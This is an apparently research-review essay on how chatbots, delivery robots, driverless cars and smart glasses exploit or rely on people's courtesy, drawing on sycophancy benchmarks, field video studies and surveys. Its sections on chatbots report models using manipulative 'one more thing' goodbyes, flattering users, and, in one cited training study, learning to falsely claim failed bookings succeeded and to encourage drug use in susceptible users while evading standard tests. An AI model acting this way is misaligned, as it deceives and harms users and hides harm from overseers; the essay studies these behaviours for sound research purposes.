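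The evidence for politeness comes from a different measure, in which coders read 250 of the conversations that continued. About 43% of the participants in these conversations answered politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". Another, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, suggested meeting again after eight in the evening.

The most effective reply seems to rely more on curiosity than on courtesy, though the two are hard to separate here. Coders classed everyone who answered it as curious because of replies such as "Sure what is it?", which could also be simple politeness towards someone who has one more thing to say.

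Some of the extra time may have little to do with manipulation. The plain goodbye closed the conversation, while several of the other replies asked a question or left something unsaid, and people usually respond to such remarks. A friendly question such as "Did you have a nice time?" would have been a better comparison than the plain goodbye. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have been keen to leave.

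In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. The tactic evidently works without a long relationship, which makes it more plausible that a robot could use it on someone it has just met.

People resented the needy and coercive replies, but they were no more inclined to give up the app after the "one more thing" reply than after a neutral ending. If a developer trained a model to avoid complaints and the loss of customers, the training might therefore remove the replies users dislike most and leave the one that keeps them in the app longest.

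### Protecting the user's face

People who ask for advice risk losing face. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as a model protecting a user's face more than the situation warrants. In one example, a person asked whether it was wrong to hang bags of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. A human adviser said yes, because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

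The ELEPHANT benchmark compared eight models with human advisers on 3,027 personal questions. The models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for the humans, and accepted the assumptions behind the question in 90%, compared with 60%. It also used posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. When the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 42% of cases.

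Strangers on that forum are an unusually blunt group to compare a model with, because they will never meet the poster and the poster has asked for a verdict. A friend talking to the poster in person might have sounded more like GPT-4o.

Later experiments tested how such replies affect people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 Americans discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. After eight rounds of chat, people with the endorsing model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger among 1,605 people who imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after the endorsing replies,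 compared with 75% after the disapproving ones.

Participants still rated the endorsing model as better and were 13% more inclined to use it again. This supports an essential step in the reward mechanism, which is that users approve of replies that help them save face even when those replies make them less willing to repair a relationship. Participants trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it did not influence them any less.

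The experiments had no neutral model, so disapproval may have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic. They also measured intentions straight after the chat, and some people who meant to apologise will not have done so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a neutral AI, and its title gives the finding.

The person who loses most may be someone who never used the chatbot, such as a sister still waiting for an apology. A friend who takes one side in a family quarrel may know the sister, or may have to hear about the quarrel for months, so the friend has some reason to suggest making up. A chatbot gets only one side's account and has no stake in the outcome.

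### Results for more recent models

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran parts of ELEPHANT on four models from 2026, using both the consumer apps and the interface for software developers. Their figures combine four forms of sycophancy. Companies have since released newer models.

| Model | Sycophantic in the consumer app | Sycophantic through the developer interface |
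|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 82% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 47% |

Researchers nearly always test models through the developer interface, so they may have underestimated what most users encounter. The gap also suggests that a company can change how much a model protects face without retraining it, perhaps through the hidden instructions an app adds to each conversation. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature caused the gap.

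One of the four forms, telling both people in a quarrel that they weren't in the wrong, is particularly hard to defend. The researchers tested for it by presenting each quarrel separately from each person's point of view. DeepSeek cleared both people in 82% of quarrels through the developer interface and 43% in its app. Some of this may be general leniency, because the model could answer only that the person was or wasn't in the wrong.

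Crude flattery seems to have become less common. In an audit cited by Klem and Peters, Kirgis and colleagues rated overt praise in long conversations and found less than half as much from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o. The two tests measure different things, but together they suggest that a developer can reduce a model's compliments while the model still accepts users' assumptions and softens its criticism.

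### The case for warmth and tact

Much of what ELEPHANT counts as sycophancy is ordinary kindness. Someone whose father has just died may want comfort, and a reply that challenged her assumptions would be cruel. Tact also makes people more likely to take advice.

*FIGS* (2026) tested this objection with replies written to score as low as possible on three of ELEPHANT's measures. These cold replies passed the benchmark, but most failed a separate test of whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. A developer who trained a model only to lower its ELEPHANT score could therefore make it a worse adviser.

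Flattery doesn't always do measurable harm. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed policy or wrote emails with AI personas, and rated the sycophantic ones higher than an objective one for respect and satisfaction. The sycophantic personas were much less accurate when users pushed back, but the study detected no difference in the quality of the finished emails or in how often people changed their opinions.

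The objection is a good reason not to count every warm reply as a fault, but it does not justify endorsing bad conduct. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately in one experiment and found that a friendly tone made no significant difference to people's willingness to make amends, while endorsing the user's conduct reduced it. A chatbot can therefore sympathise with a user and still tell him that he owes his sister an apology.

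Developers may find it harder to separate warmth from sycophancy in training. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which offers a questionnaire for rating chatbots, warns that the warmth people want may make an AI sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026, cited by Klem and Peters) found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Whether rewards are to blame

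Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards replies that raters prefer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On ELEPHANT, the models scored 41% to 53% after learning to predict text, and 75% to 84% after the next stage, in which they imitated example answers. Preference training came after that and changed little, raising sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons across three benchmarks, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

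These models thus acquired most of their sycophancy by imitating example answers, before anyone rewarded them for pleasing people. But larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of those answers, so the small models may have copied a habit that rewards had created in the larger ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but cannot test it, because the larger models' developers do not disclose how they trained them.

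An earlier experiment used users' ratings directly as the reward, with other models playing the users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on the ratings its replies received. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

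In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings to an assistant that admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Travellers normally take a booking clerk's word, which is safe partly because a clerk who lies will have to face them later. In this setting, the user rated the assistant before they could discover the lie.

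In another setting, which resembled therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. To see why so few were enough, suppose each of 98 ordinary users gives one point for good advice and none for harmful advice, while each of 2 susceptible users gives one point for harmful advice and none for good. Giving everybody good advice earns 98 points, and giving everybody harmful advice earns 2. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the advice it rewards earns 100. The extra reward is small, but the ordinary users' ratings don't discourage this behaviour because those users still get good advice.

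Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the manipulative models, and a test that averages over all users can easily miss harm that reaches only one in fifty of them.

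Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so their experiment shows how such feedback affects a model in training, but not how much of it real people give. They saw similar behaviour in a larger model with 27 billion parameters. More recent models may also be better at influencing people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models were better at shifting people's opinions on controversial topics, and that the more persuasive ones generally drew more positive reactions. That would make their influence harder to notice from users' ratings.

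### From text to voices and bodies

Almost all of this evidence comes from typed conversation. One test with sound, *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), measures sycophancy in models that process audio, including whether they abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. The models tended to be more sycophantic when the speech was faster, although there were many exceptions. This test covers how models react to voices, but researchers also need to measure how people react to a model's voice to learn whether it can exploit courtesy. They could, for example, repeat the goodbye experiment over the phone, where the effect might be larger because silence is more awkward on a call than in a chat window.

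Researchers are studying similar questions in robots that run on language models. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) proposes a model of how such agents persuade people and cites an investigation of deceptive patterns in social robots that use language models.

The results for text probably carry over best to companion robots. A robot that gets its words from a sycophantic model is likely to protect its owner's self-image too, and a company that sells subscriptions has the same reason to keep the owner talking. A body could add to the pressure, as in the experiment where people threw books away for a robot beside them but not for one on a screen. A body could also reduce the pressure, because a person can walk out of the room without answering the robot.

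The findings apply less well to delivery robots and driverless cars, which hardly talk to the people they pass. Their developers are more likely to reward a quick, safe journey than approval. The same mechanism could still operate if pedestrians reliably stepped aside and the reward counted only speed and collisions, because not slowing down would increase the robot's reward. Training on real streets would be slower than training a chatbot on millions of conversations, though developers can also use simulated pedestrians. Unlike a chatbot's users, who can rate its responses, pedestrians who step off the kerb for a robot give no rating, so their inconvenience affects its training only if the developer measures it.

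## Field observation of robots and driverless cars in public places

Pedestrians seldom report stepping off the kerb for a delivery robot, so researchers have observed them in public. On streets in Britain, Estonia, South Korea and the United States, and at a large European airport, people routinely made room for commercial robots, usually without a word, and some freed robots that had got stuck. This help saves the operators time and money. Driverless cars need similar cooperation, but they can disrupt it by stopping in a way that looks like yielding. People also take advantage of the machines, for example by blocking their way to see what happens.

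### How video analysis works

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) followed two floor-cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, on their normal rounds of an airport and recorded six hours of video. After watching all of it, they picked out 40 episodes, lasting 10 seconds to 3 minutes, in which something had gone wrong, gone unusually smoothly or seemed typical. They discussed these as a group, then transcribed 22 shorter clips moment by moment to establish who moved, stopped or looked up, and in what order.

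The order of events matters because the same movement can mean something different a second later. A passenger who steps aside before a robot turns has predicted its course, but if the robot has already turned, the passenger is getting out of its way.

*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) analyses a clip from England in which a window cleaner saw a delivery robot coming, stopped work and made space for it. A person would probably have hurried through the gap, but the robot slowed down. The cleaner said "come on, then" and "hurry up", and gave it a little kick. A simple count of attacks on robots would include the kick but miss that the cleaner had just stopped work to let the robot pass.

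Video also captures adjustments that people would hardly remember in an interview, such as lifting a bag to squeeze past. The people on the street had not agreed to help any researcher, unlike the students in the laboratory whom a robot begged not to switch it off.

Without a comparison group, however, video can't establish what caused a reaction. The researchers didn't film a cleaner pushing an ordinary machine through the same crowds, which might have annoyed passengers as well. Brown and colleagues also chose clips for what they revealed, so the 40 episodes don't show how often the robots caused trouble. Their cameras may have drawn extra attention to the robots. The researchers filmed openly and wore signs saying so, and nobody asked what they were doing. Some passengers gave them civil inattention, glancing at them briefly and moving on.

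### Three troubles at an airport

The cleaning robots had trouble with three things that passengers judge at a glance: where other people are going, who is with whom, and what a place is for. In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child, who were not travelling together, crossed a hall towards one of the robots:

1. The robot could have kept moving and been out of the way before they arrived, but it stopped in the middle of their path.
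2. Both pairs stopped short. For a few seconds nobody moved, because they couldn't tell whether the robot was waiting for them or had broken down.
3. They decided to walk round it, the couple on one side and the mother and child on the other.
4. Almost at once the robot started again, into the path that the mother and child had just chosen.
5. The mother pulled her child by the hand and they nearly ran to get past, while the robot turned slightly towards them.
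6. The couple looked back and stared at it.

A pedestrian who swerves also signals to others to leave that space free, much like the body gloss that Goffman described. The robot took that space instead, so the mother had to adjust a second time.

At an airport café, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a queue. They opened a path for it, and it stopped and wiggled. The second person widened the gap further. The robot then turned away and went round the far side of the queue, where the third person had to move too. Anyone can see that three strangers in a queue belong together for the moment, and that only the counter is beyond them.

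A robot went back and forth among people waiting for their companions outside a busy toilet. It drove between a couple and their luggage, forcing them to snatch up their bags, and later stopped in front of the toilet door. Brown and colleagues point out that people understand such scenes partly from experience, and a robot has no experience of needing a toilet or guarding a suitcase.

The robots mostly avoided collisions, and each delay was short. They saved the cleaning staff some time, but the staff also had to supervise them, and once had to drive one away from a gate where it had got stuck among passengers leaving a plane. By the definition used here, this is a mild case of exploitation. The airport gains because passengers keep adjusting to the robots, which don't adjust in return as another pedestrian would. Ten times as many robots behaving this way might block a corridor.

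### Accommodation work

Pelikan and colleagues use the term "accommodation work" for the everyday effort that people make for robots. They filmed for three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton, where the company Starship runs knee-high, six-wheeled delivery robots. They placed some of the orders themselves so that they could follow a robot from shop to customer. Most passers-by paid the robots very little attention but constantly made room for them. Two people walking side by side moved into single file and edged past a lamp post. A restaurant worker pulled in a trolley and waited for a robot to pass before putting the second of two traffic cones by an open basement door.

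People also gave robots priority that they would not normally give each other. In Britain, someone walking alone usually goes round a group, and a person pushing a buggy can often expect to go first where space is tight. *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti, 2025) describes clips from the same fieldwork in which both customs were reversed. Three people walking together curved around a robot, although the pavement was wide. A pedestrian with a buggy moved close to the shop fronts, then had to stop completely while a robot drove past, and blew out their cheeks in exasperation. Pelikan and colleagues point out that people who accommodate a robot do not necessarily accept it.

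For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two Seoul districts where delivery robots had been running for more than a year. People still consistently gave way, so novelty may not fully explain the behavior, and the robots rarely moved aside first. The robots sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice asking people to let them pass. In the more crowded district, many people were on their phones and few looked down, so they often nearly collided with the knee-high robots. Cheon and Shin wrote the paper mainly to introduce their method, and they describe these findings as partial.

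### Freeing robots that get stuck

Some people help robots as well as stepping aside for them. In *With a Little Help of Humans*, Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022) studied how people in Tallinn, Estonia, treated Starship robots in the snow. Dobrosovestnova watched the streets for an hour or two on each of four days in December 2021 and saw five acts of help, which she describes in her doctoral thesis, *Inconsequential Encounters* (2025). In three cases, passers-by cleared snow with a foot or gave the robot a gentle push. In the other two, one person lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's way and another pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing.

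She also collected 194 social media posts. Many people called the robots cute, and one scolded someone for filming a struggling robot instead of helping it. Others were less sure that helping was right. One argued that the developers needed to see where their product failed, and that help from passers-by would prevent this. The posts probably overstate the public's affection, because she found them through a hashtag about the robots and a Facebook page devoted to the delivery service, both of which are likely to attract fans.

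Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* reports that police officers stopped traffic for a robot that had just struggled out of the snow, and then asked the public to be "humane towards the robots, too".

In *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) describe 25 hours of observing robots from the startup Kiwibot during a 2021 city pilot in Pittsburgh. Passers-by reacted to the robots in different ways. When a wheel sank into the verge, one woman inspected the robot for a minute, spoke to it softly, lifted it out and patted it, then walked on smiling to herself. A man who came across another stuck robot posed his dog in front of it for a photograph and did not help it.

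### Who gains from the help

The woman in Pittsburgh seems to have enjoyed helping. The company gained more tangibly, since it might otherwise have had to send an employee. Weinberg and colleagues report complaints in some of the Tallinn posts that people were giving delivery companies free labour. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) examines the collective human work that keeps delivery robots running, while *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) considers bystanders as potential helpers when a robot is unsure what to do.

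During the Pittsburgh pilot, residents placed only 9 orders, and Kiwibot simulated another 1,400 to create more encounters between robots and pedestrians. The robots carried nothing on the simulated trips, and people on the pavement had no way of knowing. A passer-by might reasonably have helped a robot so that a customer's dinner would arrive on time, but anyone who freed one on a delivery run was almost certainly helping an empty robot. The pilot was meant to inform the city's policy, and the city did learn from it. The city also held ten public events to explain the robots. A code on top of each robot led to more information, but the researchers never saw anyone scan it.

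Someone who helps a stranger get a car out of snow is unlikely to be exploited, because the stranger didn't want to get stuck, will try to avoid it next time, and might help somebody else. A robot company, however, can decide how often its robots need help. Kiwibot, for example, kept its robots indoors in heavy rain and snow. A company exploits people's kindness if it regularly sends its fleet into deep snow with too few staff to retrieve it, because passers-by will do the job for free. It is hardly exploiting anyone if an unexpected snowfall leaves a few robots needing a push. Embarrassment limits how often people ask for favours, but it doesn't limit a company in the same way.

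The observations can't show which of these happened in Tallinn. To find out, researchers would need the company's records of how many robots got stuck, how many it expected strangers to free, and how many employees it had on call. Pelikan and colleagues likewise did not study the operators who monitor the English fleets remotely.

Stepping aside for a robot is harder to judge than pushing one out of a snowdrift, because people step aside for each other all day. The pedestrian with the buggy had the clearest grievance, because another person would normally have seen the buggy and waited. The robot could not do this, and its owner got a faster delivery as a result.

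### When a stop looks like yielding

In videos of driverless cars, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen saw that it can be difficult to work out why a car has stopped. In 2023, they named this difficulty the "halting problem", after the computer science problem of working out whether a program will ever finish.

Suppose two cars meet where only one can pass. If a human driver stops with nothing in the way, the other driver takes this as an offer to go first and sets off. A driverless car may have stopped only because its software was uncertain, and it may start moving again just as the other car does. Both then brake, and each is less able to predict what the other will do.

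The videos came from social media, where people tend to post odd and alarming moments rather than smooth encounters with driverless cars. They show that these standoffs happen, but we can't tell from them whether standoffs occur on one journey in ten or one in ten thousand, or whether cars on the road in 2026 still cause them as often.

Delivery robots cause the same confusion. Reeves and colleagues describe a robot at the entrance to an English shopping centre that braked for a pedestrian walking quickly across its path. A second pedestrian, who had been waiting for the robot to pass, saw it stop and began to walk, apparently thinking it was their turn. The robot then drove towards this second pedestrian, who had to hurry out of the way.

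The halting problem is mostly a breach of a norm rather than an exploitation of one, since a standoff also delays the car's passengers. But it can weaken a useful signal. People who have learned that a driverless car's stop may not be a signal to cross will hesitate even when the car is letting them cross.

### Waymo's cars in 2026

On November 11, 2026, California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running cars without a human driver on the state's freeways. Several of its cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company had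 also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

Both freeway incidents resemble the cleaning robots' difficulty in recognizing what a place is for. Drivers can usually use an empty lane, but most people would understand that a line of slow police cars has emptied it on purpose. The resemblance may be superficial, because the stated causes don't include what the cars' software detected.

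Waymo nevertheless has a very good safety record. Fortune reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. This matters to pedestrians because giving way to a car is much safer if the car also stops reliably for people who haven't seen it. The figure doesn't measure how often the cars block lanes or confuse people by stopping, since neither usually injures anyone.

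A more assertive car might cause fewer standoffs. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that Waymo had been making its cars more assertive because overly cautious driving had disrupted traffic. The article doesn't establish whether other people now give way more often. If they do, Waymo's cars save time because other people are cautious, which is fair as long as the cars still brake for anyone who doesn't move. A useful test would count standoffs, crashes, hard braking by other drivers and pedestrians who step back, both before and after such a change.

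### People who take advantage of robots

The Pittsburgh pilot recorded 17 incidents involving other people or vehicles. Seven people kicked a robot, three tipped one over or threw it into a dumpster, and there were three cases of vandalism. The robots also collided with a vehicle and with someone sitting at a café. The 13 hostile acts amount to slightly less than one per hundred delivery trips, though residents and operators may not have reported every such act.

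Children were more curious than hostile. Two boys in Pittsburgh pushed and pulled a parked robot about two feet, then blocked another one and asked whether it could see them. In Seoul, adults fiddled with the robots' antennas, and some opened the lids of robots waiting outside restaurants for food, though Cheon and Shin observed that the same people kept their distance from one another. Dobrosovestnova saw no bullying in Tallinn beyond people standing in front of a robot or nudging it to see how it would react.

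*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), by Dražen Brščić and colleagues, describes how children in a Japanese shopping centre persistently obstructed a robot, insulted it and sometimes hit it. The researchers reduced the abuse by programming the robot to predict when children were likely to abuse it and move away beforehand. A person in the robot's place could have told the children off or found their parents.

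Some interference is political. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters disabled driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The tactic worked because the cars were cautious, and it gave people who had never agreed to share their streets with the cars a way to object. Pelikan and colleagues link such protests to designers' neglect of the people who have to accommodate robots.

Pedestrians could also exploit a cautious car just to save time, as the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball predicted using game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose stepping into the road saves a woman 20 seconds, and she considers being hit as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. If a human driver would fail to stop one time in 100,000, her expected loss is 100 seconds, so she waits. If a driverless car would fail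 only one time in 2 million, her expected loss is 5 seconds, so she steps out. Making the car safer therefore leads more pedestrians to step in front of it, which delays its passengers.

Here pedestrians exploit the machine, the reverse of a robot gaining from people's politeness. Fear of being hit, and of angry drivers, had kept pedestrians from abusing the rule that cars stop for them, and a reliable driverless car removes much of that fear. Millard-Ball predicts this effect, and testing it would require comparing how often people step out in front of driverless and ordinary cars on the same street. If he is right, companies will have a stronger reason to make their cars assertive, and pedestrians who never took advantage of the cars will have to put up with that assertiveness too.

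### How bystanders explain odd behaviour

In Garfinkel's experiments, families looked for a sensible reason when their children behaved oddly. Reeves and colleagues think people on a street do the same when a robot's movements make little sense, and that this helps the robot fit in.

Visitors to the Paris museum explained Pepper's behaviour aloud, saying that it was dancing or that a girl had forgotten to introduce herself. Rudaz and Licoppe add that people gave these explanations in side conversations, turning towards each other and speaking about the robot in the third person. The researchers searched their recordings for bystanders who made sense of the robot's behaviour, so the examples don't show how many visitors were this generous and how many just thought it was broken.

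A charitable explanation can also hide a fault. If a robot's speech recognition fails and visitors decide that it ignored them because it was busy, they have no reason to report the problem to the museum. The museum gets fewer complaints, and the fault remains for the next visitor.

People in Pittsburgh had little information about the Kiwibots, so they made up explanations for them. A woman at a bus stop told her companions that the robot carried pizza. One of two painters had heard that it delivered post, and the other assumed that it had a camera and that somebody would know if they touched it. A construction worker told his colleagues that he had seen the robot go up and down the street all day without making a delivery, and he was very probably right, because few of the orders were real.

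## Surveys and interviews about smart glasses and listening devices

Camera glasses are harder to notice than a delivery robot, and a passenger sitting opposite a wearer may not know the device is there. That makes people's reactions hard to observe, so most of the evidence comes from asking them. In French, German and Austrian surveys from 2026, large majorities disliked the idea of a stranger's glasses recording them or felt uneasy near a wearer. There is far less evidence on how often people tell a wearer to stop.

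### Why the rules for phones don't fit glasses

Someone filming with a phone has to take it out, hold it up and point it. Tom Sulston of the Australian group Digital Rights Watch, interviewed in CIVICUS Lens' *Smart glasses are covert recording devices* (2026), argues that this lets other people walk away, change what they are doing, or ask the person to stop.

To record with camera glasses, the wearer only has to press a button on the frame or speak a command. CNIL, France's data protection regulator, notes in *Smart glasses* (2026) that glasses film whatever the wearer looks at, while a phone captures only what its user points it at. This matters most in conversation, where manners require people to look at whoever is speaking. A man who politely looks at a friend while she tells him about her divorce is also filming her in close-up if his glasses are recording.

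Smart glasses make secret filming easier and less risky than it is with a phone, and effort and risk are much of what keeps it rare. Someone filming with a phone at waist height has to pretend to be doing something else and will probably get a poor picture, while someone wearing glasses gets a good one by behaving normally. In 2013 the commentator Jeff Jarvis dismissed the alarm over Google's first smart glasses as a "technopanic".

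### How many people wear them, and what the glasses do

Global sales of smart glasses rose from about 1 million pairs in 2023 to nearly 3 million in 2024, according to market estimates in *Smart glasses* (Biéri, 2026). In 2025, Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica sold 7 million pairs of their Ray-Ban and Oakley models. That was about 60% of the market, which implies total sales of nearly 12 million. CIVICUS Lens puts Meta's share higher, at around 76%, perhaps because the two figures cover different periods.

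Lower prices help explain the growth. Google Glass cost $1,500 in 2013, whereas in 2026 the cheapest smart glasses cost about €50 and the better-known ones cost €350 to €500.

CNIL's *Smart glasses*, a compendium of positions from privacy regulators in the G7 countries, describes basic models that can't film and only play music and make calls. The most common consumer models add a voice assistant and often a camera, and more expensive ones also have a display in the lens.

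The assistant makes it harder to separate using the glasses from recording with them. Asking "what am I looking at?" may switch on the camera, and asking for a translation may switch on the microphone. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry's association, distinguishes between processing an image for a moment and storing it. The difference matters in law and for the harm that can follow, but a person across the table can't tell which is happening.

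### What 2,128 French adults told the regulator

In January 2026, the polling firm Toluna Harris Interactive surveyed 2,128 adults online for CNIL, using quotas to match the French population. *Les Français et les lunettes connectées* (Potéreau and Gouttefangeas, 2026) contains the questions and answers.

| What the survey asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| Whether the glasses are a problem for people's privacy | 67% agreed, 14% disagreed |
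| How they would feel near a wearer in public (up to three answers from a list) | 41% wary, 30% curious, 24% ill at ease, 14% indifferent |
| Whether the risk of filming people without consent is higher than with a smartphone | 81% said higher, 3% lower |
| Whether it would bother them if someone filmed or photographed them with the glasses without telling them | 86% yes, 13% no |
| Whether they would want to be told | 91% yes, 8% no |

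CNIL has publicised the 67% figure most, but everyone surveyed had first read a description of the glasses that mentioned cameras and microphones. They then agreed or disagreed with a statement that gave filming without consent and surveillance as examples. Earlier, the pollsters had asked people who already knew of the glasses for any words or impressions that came to mind. Nearly half mentioned technology or innovation, 4% mentioned a camera, and only 2% mentioned privacy.

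Only 36% of respondents agreed that the glasses harm the wearer's health, so they were not simply agreeing with every criticism. Together, the two privacy results show that most people think the glasses threaten privacy when somebody raises the subject, but few think of it unprompted, and passengers on a train with a wearer get no such prompt.

Many people who would object to secret filming would also like to own smart glasses. *How do the French view smart glasses?* (Biéri, 2026) reports that 36% of adults would like a pair, although only 1% had one. Of those who wanted a pair, 91% expected to take photos or videos with it, which is about 33% of all adults. All but 14% of adults said that being filmed without being told would bother them, so at least 19% both want to film with the glasses and would be bothered if someone filmed them without telling them. These views are not necessarily inconsistent,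 because these people may intend to tell others when they film.

Older women mind undisclosed filming most but are among the least likely to recognise smart glasses. In the 65 and over age group, 27% of women said they knew exactly what smart glasses were, compared with 66% of men aged 25 to 34. Among women aged 50 and over, 68% said undisclosed filming would definitely bother them, compared with 57% of all adults.

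### The same worry from opposite sides

Bitkom's members sell this technology, but its survey found that 76% of Germans aged 16 and over did not want other people's glasses to record them, and 82% thought it important to mark recording clearly. But 43% had used smart glasses or would like to. Schmidt (2026) reports in *Die Zukunft des Sehens?* that, in the same survey, 15% had already used a pair and 52% ruled out wearing one.

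In Austria, the campaign group #aufstehn, which wants a ban, commissioned a survey of people aged 16 and over. It found that 69% felt uneasy when people around them wore smart glasses, and 41% felt very uneasy, according to APA-OTS's *Umfrage zeigt* (2026). The German word "verunsichert" covers both feeling unsettled and feeling unsure, so some respondents may only have meant that they wouldn't know whether the camera was on.

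Surveys by an industry group and by a campaign for a ban both found that more than two-thirds of the public were concerned, even though a sponsor can influence a result through its choice of questions. A 2024 Monash University survey of more than 1,000 Australians, described in *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*, found that owners thought the glasses improved their self-image and social ties, while non-users feared intrusions on privacy and social disruption.

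### Bruna's interviews with wearers and non-wearers

Surveys give little idea of why people film or when they find it acceptable. *The connected gaze*, by Yann Bruna, a sociologist at the University of Paris-Nanterre, draws on long interviews with 22 people between March and August 2026. Seven used smart glasses, and most of them came from social media groups devoted to the subject. Bruna found the other 15, who did not use the glasses, through personal contacts, and made sure to include rural people and people with less cultural capital (roughly, education and cultural knowledge). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, paid for the study and published it in October 2026.

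Wearers liked filming what they saw without interrupting the experience. They recorded landscapes and concerts, and found these videos more authentic than phone videos because nobody had stopped to frame the shot. One man was frustrated when he walked on the beach without his glasses, which he had left at home, because his phone could not share exactly what he was seeing. Younger people praised the glasses for making Instagram and TikTok videos, where even stacking shelves in a hypermarket can be watchable if viewers feel as though they are doing it themselves. Some people complained that the glasses could not zoom.

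This enthusiasm suggests that most wearers have no interest in spying on anyone. But they value being able to film without interrupting what they are doing, and without that interruption bystanders get no warning. This is true even when a wearer films a concert to remember it, though the likely harm is smaller than when a wearer wants to catch people unawares.

Bruna ties acceptable recording to the filmer's intention and to places of "implicit consent", where being present can be taken as agreement. A concert is an obvious candidate, because anyone in the crowd can see hundreds of raised phones. Workplaces and schools are harder cases. The idea fits contextual integrity well, because what may be recorded depends on the setting. But a person who accepts phones she can see and turn away from at a concert hasn't necessarily accepted cameras she can't identify. Judging the filmer's intention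 is even harder, because she would have to guess it from a stranger's face.

From the interviews, Bruna also describes people filming defensively, so that they will have proof if something goes wrong. Some non-users were torn between resisting the glasses and regretting that they had not had a pair on when they needed one. A cyclist whom a car has just forced into the kerb could easily feel that way. Such a recording may be the only protection a weaker party has. But it also changes ordinary encounters. Small collisions and sharp words normally end with an apology and are then forgotten, and someone who films in case of trouble treats everyone in view as a possible offender.

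Bruna found that the observer and the observed are unequal, partly because people differ so much in how well they understand the glasses. The French survey's gap between young men and older women shows how wide that difference can be. But Bruna also found that the same people increasingly both observe and are observed, and sometimes the observer has less power. In Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, a human resources director at a Belgian supermarket chain complains that employees, some of them from trade unions, secretly record internal meetings with glasses and publish the recordings or use them as leverage. The director is not neutral, and a union member might call the same recordings evidence.

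Twenty-two interviews can show what kinds of reasons people have, but not how common each reason is. Fans recruited from online groups are also likely to be keener on the glasses than customers who bought them to listen to music.

### What people made of Google Glass

Similar questions arose when Google launched Glass in 2013. Biéri cites a US survey from that year by the company BiTE Interactive, in which only 10% of respondents were willing to wear Glass and 45% feared it would be awkward and socially inappropriate. People called wearers who ignored others' discomfort "Glassholes".

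For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Tamara Denning, Zakariya Dehlawi and Tadayoshi Kohno interviewed 31 bystanders over 12 sessions in cafés with such a device in view. Most were indifferent or negative. Those who thought the glasses made a difference said that they were still unusual and that they made recording subtler and easier than other cameras did. How much people minded depended partly on what they were doing at the time, and they were interested in being asked for permission.

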